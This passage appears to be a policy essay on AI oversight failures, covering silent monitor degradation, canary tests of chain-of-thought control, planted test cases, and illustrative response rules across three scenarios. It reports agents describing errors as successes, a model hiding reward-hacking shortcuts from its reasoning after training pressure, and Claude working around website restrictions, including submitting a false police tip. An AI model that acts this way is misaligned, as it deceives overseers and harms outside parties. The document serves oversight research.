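All of these responses begin when a person or system detects that an input is missing. In a silent failure, data keep arriving, so nothing triggers the response. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) separates cases where a controller can see a proposed action and the records about it from cases where the records have become unreliable or the action takes place outside the controller's view. In the latter two cases, the controller can't judge properly, and a fail-closed rule doesn't help unless another check reveals the problem.

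Sometimes the agent's own report is unreliable. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, describes an eight-week study by Wu (2026) of silent failures in a working system. In one type, which Wu calls "fail-plausible", the model describes an error as a success. A monitor that reads only the description would record the task as completed. Checking the result itself, for example by opening the file the agent reported saving, would catch this failure.

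An input can also lose its meaning while all the monitoring software works. In a case Google described in October 2026, a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways to score well without properly doing the task) accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning as well during a small training run. Mentions of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61% during training, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, according to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

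The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs in the solutions are a good guide, then for every 1,000 shortcuts at the start there were 1,260 at the end, and the number of silent ones roughly quadrupled, from 112 to about 459. Someone who followed only the mentions would have seen a 61% fall and might have reported that the problem was nearly under control.

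Google had fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the change, because mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty. The run was small and wasn't part of any production model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why the company doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

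Anthropic has had accidents like Google's. It found that several misconfigurations had caused a fraction of its training runs to train on written reasoning. The company tries to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its actual reasoning, and it has since added technical measures to make the mistake less likely.

### The "Loss of Oversight" report

In a May 2026 report, Taylor and colleagues examined how often this kind of loss could happen. They interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, government, nonprofits and universities, reviewed the literature and did their own analysis. They identified more than twenty ways oversight could degrade. Some have already begun, such as models getting better at recognising tests, while others depend on design choices developers haven't made yet.

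Today's models mostly reason and store their memories in text that people can read. A future model might reason entirely in its internal activity, or store its memories as lists of numbers. Monitors of written reasoning would then permanently lose their input. The experts disagreed about whether such designs will become dominant.

They also disagreed about whether monitoring and controlling actions would be enough to prevent harm. If so, a developer could lose the written reasoning and still operate under tighter limits. Otherwise, the graded response described above could only replace the lost input for a short time while the developer repaired it.

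UK AISI considers current methods largely effective for today's systems, but worries that they depend on features of those systems that may not last and that the newer methods aren't ready to replace them. Developers don't routinely track many of these features, so some of the loss could go unnoticed. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers track and report changes in these features, design systems that stay open to oversight, and invest in the newer methods as fallbacks. The report rests partly on expert judgement about systems that don't exist yet, so the number of pathways is weak evidence of how likely a serious loss is. But the Google case shows that at least one of the mechanisms is real.

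### Testing the monitor

A heartbeat shows only that a monitor is switched on, so staff can test whether the monitor still works by planting cases, like the fake incidents that test a reporting channel. Suppose they plant 50 harmless imitations of forbidden actions each day, and the monitor normally catches 90% of them, or 45. They could raise an alarm whenever it catches 38 or fewer, which would happen by chance only about once a year if the monitor were working normally. If the true detection rate fell to 60%, the alarm would almost certainly sound within a day. If it fell to 80%, the alarm would take three or four days on average.

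The planted cases should pass through the whole system, from the agent's tools to the person who gets the alert, and cover every place the model runs. One planted request on Anthropic's contractor platforms could have revealed on the first day that the filters there were off.

Planted cases test only for problems that someone has thought of. Wu's study found that audits could stop known failures from returning but couldn't predict new ones. Planted cases also don't show whether the text a monitor reads still reflects the model's behaviour. During Google's training run, a monitor could have caught every planted mention of a shortcut while real mentions became less and less reliable as a guide to what the model did. Google could see the problem because it also measured signs of shortcuts in the solutions. Developers can routinely compare such measures and investigate when two that used to move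 together start to diverge.

A developer can also test whether a model's written reasoning is likely to remain useful for monitoring. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* describes a "canary eval", an early-warning test of how well a model can follow instructions about the form of its reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. A low score is reassuring because it suggests that the model has little control over what its reasoning reveals. The 13 models OpenAI tested scored between 0.1% and 15.4% across more than 13,000 tasks. OpenAI planned to publish these scores with its new models, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking.

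The test gives a warning only if someone runs it. Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of this control than any current model, and that nobody knew when it came out because the test didn't exist yet. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, calls monitoring of written reasoning "fragile" and wants developers to publish standard tests of how well it works. A low canary score isn't enough by itself. OpenAI notes that training pressure on the reasoning, as in Google's accident, could still make the reasoning less informative.

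Developers should decide in advance how they will respond to a bad result. If the canary score rises past a set level, or the monitor starts missing planted cases, the simplest rule is to treat the input as lost and apply the graded response, even though the data are still arriving.

### Cutting off the internet

In October 2026 Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, a step much like the third part of that response. It had found that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the disclosure prompted a White House directive for AI companies to secure their systems.

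One of the actions was a false tip about unsolved murders that Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted to a Philadelphia police site in July. The police marked it as spam, so it seems to have done little damage. But Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to "After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip..." (Fortune, October 2026). Reviewing transcripts afterwards could find the tip but not retract it. A graded response would treat submitting a form to an outside organisation as irreversible and hold the submission whenever no working monitor could check it first.

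The classifier Anthropic built in August might not have caught the tip either, because an agent already allowed to browse can fill in a form without escaping from anything. Removing browsing access is more reliable because it doesn't depend on a monitor recognising each bad action.

During the suspension, evaluations that need the live web have to wait or use copies of websites, which may be less realistic. The suspension also leaves a gap, because it applies to evaluations and some of the actions happened during internal use, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). Before restoring access, Anthropic could have Claude work on copied websites with planted forms and check that a live monitor holds every submission the task doesn't call for.

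## A set of rules tested on three blackouts

Anthropic cut off internet access only after it found the problem. A developer or regulator that wants to respond sooner has to write its rules before any data go missing. The following rules are invented to illustrate how the mechanisms could work together. No government or company has adopted them, and the numbers are guesses.

| | Evaluation results | Incident reports | Chip heartbeats |
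|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The tester misses its due date or announces that it will | A quarterly return is late, or near misses fall below a quarter of their usual number | A chip misses two daily heartbeats in a row, or the total suddenly falls |
| Substitute evidence | Tests by an outside evaluator from an agreed list | Planted incidents and public transcripts | Records from power and network companies, then site visits |
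| Assumed value | The model has reached the danger threshold | The highest quarterly count of the past two years | The chips are training a model at full speed |
| Time limit | None for a new model; for one in use, the margin left by its last valid test | 30 days from the last record confirmed as complete | Three days from the last heartbeat |
| End state | At most a small trial on the developer's servers | No new uses and no stronger models | The owner keeps the chips idle |
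| Recovery test | The tester's tools give an older model its old score | The channel reports at least 16 of 20 planted incidents | Three heartbeats in a row from the registered place |

Each party also has its own job.

| Lost indicator | Regulator | Developer or chip owner | Automated monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation results | Keeps a duty team at work | Gives the outside evaluator full access | Checks the new model's irreversible actions before they take effect |
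| Incident reports | Plants the test incidents | Repairs the channel and searches old transcripts | Sends a daily heartbeat and flags near misses |
| Chip heartbeats | Asks power and network companies what happened | Declares its backup generators in advance | Counts missing heartbeats by hour and region |

### Case 1: The testing body closes for 43 days

The US government tests AI models through a centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In May 2026 the centre agreed to evaluate models from three more companies before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Suppose a centre like this has promised test results for a much stronger model by day 12, but a government shutdown closes it on day 1.

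The duty team stays at work, but people could disagree about how big it should be. In the 2025 shutdown, the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons sent 1,400 staff home and kept about 400, according to AIP's *The Week of Oct. 27, 2025* (2025). Seven people stayed at each of its field offices for the Los Alamos and Sandia laboratories. A team of seven could receive files and order an emergency stop, but it probably couldn't run a full evaluation. A critic might propose exempting all the testers from shutdowns instead, which would be simpler and better if the legislature agreed.

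The body has announced that it will miss its date, so the outside evaluator starts on day 1. The developer's staff already use the new model, and the automated monitor holds any irreversible action it can't check.

On day 21 the evaluator reports that the model is clearly below the threshold for helping to make pathogens. The hacking result is inconclusive, partly because the government has secret test material that the evaluator lacks. The developer can now offer the model, with its strongest safeguards, to 5,000 vetted customers, but can't publish the weights.

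A strict critic would reject the trial, treating the model like a new drug and allowing nothing until the government finished. The developer might instead want automatic approval, as companies selling shares can get. The trial is a compromise that works only if the developer can withdraw the model quickly, and even then one of the 5,000 customers could do permanent harm first. If the hacking test had shown danger instead of an unclear result, the rules should not allow a trial.

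The developer will also point out that foreign rivals aren't waiting. Its competitors at home may have made the same argument. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic's policy now makes any slowdown depend on verifiable measures by its rivals. If capability doubles every four months, a rival improves by about 28% in 43 days. But the rules delay the first customers by only nine days, from day 12 to day 21, in which time the rival improves by about 5%. The objection therefore seems fairly weak here, though it would be much stronger if shutdowns were common or outside tests took months.

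Jackson (2026) answers differently in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, arguing that the value of AI depends on how much of the benefit remains after the costs of accidents and misuse. A country that releases models faster could still gain less from them. Rivals have emergency plans too. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that a Chinese standards committee has adopted the four phases of the country's emergency law, from prevention to reconstruction, for AI emergencies. That doesn't show that a Chinese developer would delay a release, and the paper adds that much of the technical work remains.

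When the testing body reopens on day 44, three weaker models have joined the queue. Each test takes ten days and the rules put the strongest model first, so its result arrives on day 53 and the last of the others on day 83. Smaller developers could fairly complain about this wait. A lighter rule would let a model go ahead on the outside evaluator's result alone if it is no stronger than those already on sale. I see little risk in that unless the model's weights will be public.

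### Case 2: A developer's incident reports stop

A developer with 40 staff usually reports about nine near misses a quarter, nearly all of them flagged by its automated monitor. On 1 July it released a new version of its model, which it described as safer. Its quarterly return, signed and filed on time on 5 October, lists no incidents or near misses.

Suppose the regulator would have estimated beforehand a 20% chance that the reporting channel would fail that quarter, a 20% chance that the new version would cut near misses by nine-tenths, and a 60% chance of neither. If neither had happened, a quarter with no near-miss reports would be almost impossible. If the new version had cut near misses that much, such a quarter would happen about 41% of the time. The regulator should now put the chance of a failed channel at about 71% and the chance of a real improvement at about 29%, which leaves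 it too uncertain to congratulate or accuse the developer.

In the first week, the regulator plants 20 harmless incidents, and three reach the developer's incident team. A channel that catches 90% of incidents would have delivered about 18. The monitor is still on, so its heartbeat has arrived every day.

The channel has failed, but the model may also have become safer. In the second week the regulator looks for evidence that doesn't depend on the developer. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 14 experts about finding out-of-control AI systems from open sources. It rates conversations that users post online as one of the best sources and incident databases as somewhat less valuable. Suppose the regulator finds seven posts from July to September in which the model ignored a user's limits, compared with eight in the previous quarter. If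 the model had improved by nine-tenths, the regulator would expect about one.

This evidence is weak, since users may have posted more. Bollinger and colleagues warn that open sources can't detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence. Open sources are better at revealing events large enough for customers to notice, such as a 13-hour outage in December 2025 at AWS, Amazon's cloud business. A coding agent there was given a routine bug fix and decided to delete and rebuild a live system. Customers wouldn't have noticed if the agent had only come close to deleting it.

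Until it knows more, the regulator assumes 14 incidents, the total from the developer's worst quarter in two years. The last record confirmed as complete is from 28 June, so the 30-day limit ran out on 28 July, long before the return was due. The developer must immediately stop adding new uses, though it can still release the repair for its reporting channel.

A critic would say that this could ruin a small company with one big launch planned for November, and would want small firms to have 90 days instead of 30. The longer limit would have made no difference in this case, because the 90 days would have run out on 26 September. Monthly counts of near misses would have helped much more, because the regulator would have had good reason to ask questions in early August after seeing an empty July.

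Lighter treatment can still be justified, but it should depend on what the model can do and how many people use it, and a company's size is a poor guide to either. A small firm might get a shorter form and a publicly paid engineer to help with the repair. It shouldn't be exempt from the planted incidents, because they are the only part of the rule that revealed the fault.

In the fourth week the developer finds a missing setting, repairs it and reports 17 of 20 new planted incidents. The pass mark of 16 is open to dispute too. A channel that catches 90% of incidents passes about 96% of the time, and one that catches only 60% passes about 5% of the time. A stricter regulator could require 18, but then a third of the channels that catch 90% would fail and their owners would have to retest.

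By the sixth week, staff have searched the stored transcripts and found ten near misses and one incident that the law required them to report within 15 days. The regulator replaces the assumed count of 14 with 11. Records held by the developer's cloud company confirm that the fault was accidental, so there is no fine. If the developer had deleted the transcripts, the quarter would stay recorded as "unknown", and nobody could later use it as proof that the new version was safer.

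### Case 3: A tenth of the chips go silent

A registry tracks a million AI chips, and each sends one heartbeat a day. At 6 a.m. on a Tuesday, a storm cuts the power in one region and 100,000 chips lose contact.

No chip misses two heartbeats in a row on the first day, but the blackout is detectable within an hour from the total number of missing heartbeats. If 2% of heartbeats normally go missing, about 830 fail to reach the registry in an ordinary hour, compared with about 4,900 in the first hour of the storm. The monitoring software sorts the missing chips by region, and the regulator's duty officer calls the power company.

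At hour 4 the power company confirms which sites have lost supply, and the regulator suspends individual alarms for them, because 100,000 alarms about a known outage would give inspectors no new information. Thieves could still use the storm to steal chips, so the rules require inspectors to visit 20 of the sites, chosen at random, as soon as the roads are open.

The regulator next considers what the chips that stopped reporting might be doing. Running at full speed, 100,000 chips could perform 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for high-impact models, in just under three days, which is the reason for the three-day limit. The power company's meters read zero. That would normally rule out training, but backup generators don't run through those meters. The owners have declared generators for only 6,000 of the chips, which would need about 48 days to do the same work. The regulator can therefore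 relax the assumption that all 100,000 chips are running, provided it believes the declarations, which a more suspicious regulator would check against diesel deliveries.

On Friday morning, at hour 72, the power is still out and the rules produce a bad result. A hospital group owns 800 of the chips with generators. These chips have kept running through the storm, sorting scans over the hospitals' own cables. Their last heartbeats are now more than three days old, so under the rules the hospitals must switch them to idle. Power returns at hour 80, but the chips would have to stay idle for two or three more days, until their third heartbeat.

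The hospitals would lose the tool when they have the most patients. The regulator would gain almost nothing, because 800 chips running at full speed would need nearly a year to perform 10²⁵ operations. Japan's AI Safety Institute warns that organisations that can't tell how far an incident reaches may respond with "excessive system-wide suspension". Here the regulator knew how far the problem reached, but the rules didn't let it act on that knowledge.

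The rules therefore need an amendment that lets a critical service on a list agreed in advance keep up to 1,000 chips running past the limit for work those chips were already doing. The service returns to normal with its first heartbeat, and inspectors visit a random sample of these services within a week.

A general emergency exemption that any owner could claim during a disaster would go too far. A cloud company that linked 60 exempt sites of 1,000 chips each could perform 10²⁵ operations in about five days. Linked sites should therefore count as one, and no company should be able to add itself to the exemption list during a disaster. The list will omit some services that deserve an exemption, so someone has to be able to add them in an emergency.

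### Who can tighten and who can restore

The rules should name that person, give their phone number and name a deputy who lives in another region. The US decision to block Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 shows what can happen otherwise. The Commerce Department formally made the decision, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes it as the result of a "war of influence" among people close to the president. The government's testers seem to have tried the model days earlier, with little effect on the decision.

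The results of a finished test can also go unshared. According to a letter from Senator Budd's office (2026), the June executive order lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide when to share such assessments with developers and researchers. In Case 1, a duty team without that authority might have had the result but been unable to share it.

Under the illustrative rules, one named official can tighten the limits alone, at any hour. The order lapses after 72 hours unless a second official confirms it in writing. Lifting the limits takes two people, an executive at the developer and an official who has seen the recovery test. The limits are therefore easier to tighten than to lift, and a critic could reasonably say that officials will tighten them too often. The 72-hour lapse is meant to reduce that risk, and it also makes the power harder to use as a punishment against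 a company.

Federal guidance from October 2026 has some of the same parts. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) asks developers to write down their responses to defined scenarios, build software to enforce them, and verify that an agent is contained before it resumes work. (CISA is the US cybersecurity agency, and "super intelligence" is the government's new term for AI.) Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that the guidance also calls for executives to be more personally involved in pausing and restarting projects, once they know the risks. The guidance is voluntary, and it covers incidents in training and testing where an agent does something its operator didn't ask for, not a regulator closing or a region losing power.

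Companies and agencies also need to know one another's plans. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha) proposes a public registry where developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and agencies would file in advance what they will do if a given event happens, and with what resources. The registry's staff would look for gaps and overlaps. In Case 3, they might have noticed that the hospitals planned to rely on their chips in a storm while the regulator planned to have those chips switched off.

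Mengesha supports the idea with experiments on climate cooperation, in which groups of players invest to avoid a shared disaster. When the players don't know the danger threshold, investment collapses, even among those who want to cooperate. With a fixed trigger such as "two missed heartbeats", everyone at least knows when the others will act. Mengesha admits that organisations may file impressive plans that they have neither the means nor the intention to carry out, and suggests regular exercises and bonds that a company forfeits if it fails to act.

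### Plans that nobody has practised

RAND, a US research organisation, ran tabletop exercises in Europe in which participants talked through an imagined AI crisis. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* reports that, without clear triggers for declaring a national crisis, participants spent time debating what they faced instead of responding. The regulator in Case 2 could easily have lost a month to the same debate.

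Mengesha, Collins and colleagues cite a Chatham House study which found that people often had to build working relationships as they went during the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry ransomware attack and the COVID-19 pandemic. Their recommendations that are easiest to carry out are to name a lead institution for each type of crisis in advance and to check which contacts between governments and companies already exist. Roles are still unsettled in AI. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which reports on a May meeting of more than 400 people, lists clearer responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as work still to do.

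Mengesha, Collins and colleagues also estimated what a government would need in 28 imagined AI crises. In some cases where people lost control of an AI system, the response depended on 12 of the 13 capabilities the researchers rated, such as being able to contain a deployed model. All but one of the 13 generally had to be prepared in advance. If that is right, a government that has practised most of its plan may still fail. The researchers consider these results tentative because they rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice.

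Practising a single scenario isn't enough either. The UK ranked an influenza pandemic as its top national risk from 2008 to 2020, but its preparations didn't anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19. A regulator that drilled only the storm in Case 3 might do badly if a software update stopped the same 100,000 chips from reporting while they still had power. Developers could supply better scenarios. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) suggests that they share the accident scenarios from their own safety analyses with governments, for use in response plans and exercises.

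The first drill can be small. In-Q-Tel's *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) describes a 60-minute role-play about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes setting. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger exercise, a scenario that RAND has run four times with a simulated US National Security Council. Repeating an exercise matters because one group's good decision may be luck. The US Army's second AI exercise included executives from 14 technology companies and simulated a cyberwar in 2027. Afterwards, according to Breaking Defense, the Army's chief cyber adviser asked whether the right amount of human involvement might change with the situation. That question raises the emergency exemption again, and it is much better to argue about it after an exercise than during an attack.

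Other fields also publish what went wrong. CISA's *Cyber Storm IX After-Action Report* (2024) presents findings from a national exercise built around an attack on cloud services, based on questionnaires and evaluation meetings held afterwards. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of countries' readiness, records whether each country has held an emergency exercise with an AI scenario since 2024 and whether it reviews incidents afterwards. Counting exercises is a crude measure, though, because an exercise that everyone passes may just have been easy.

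The evidence for drills is weaker than their popularity suggests. None of these sources compares organisations that practised with similar ones that didn't. People in an imagined crisis also know that nobody will get hurt. In *Train as you fight* (2026), Ian West and Keith Gologorsky argue that government agencies need realistic, military-style exercises because checklists don't expose blind spots. That seems right, but they argue from experience and don't measure the effect.

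Overseers could collect better evidence cheaply by running unannounced drills. Once a quarter, a regulator could cut its own staff off from one real data feed for a day, while keeping a second copy running for safety. The regulator would record how long the staff took to notice, reach the named official, apply the limits and lift them. For the power failure, it should invite someone who runs a hospital, because that person would probably have asked about the scans long before hour 72.
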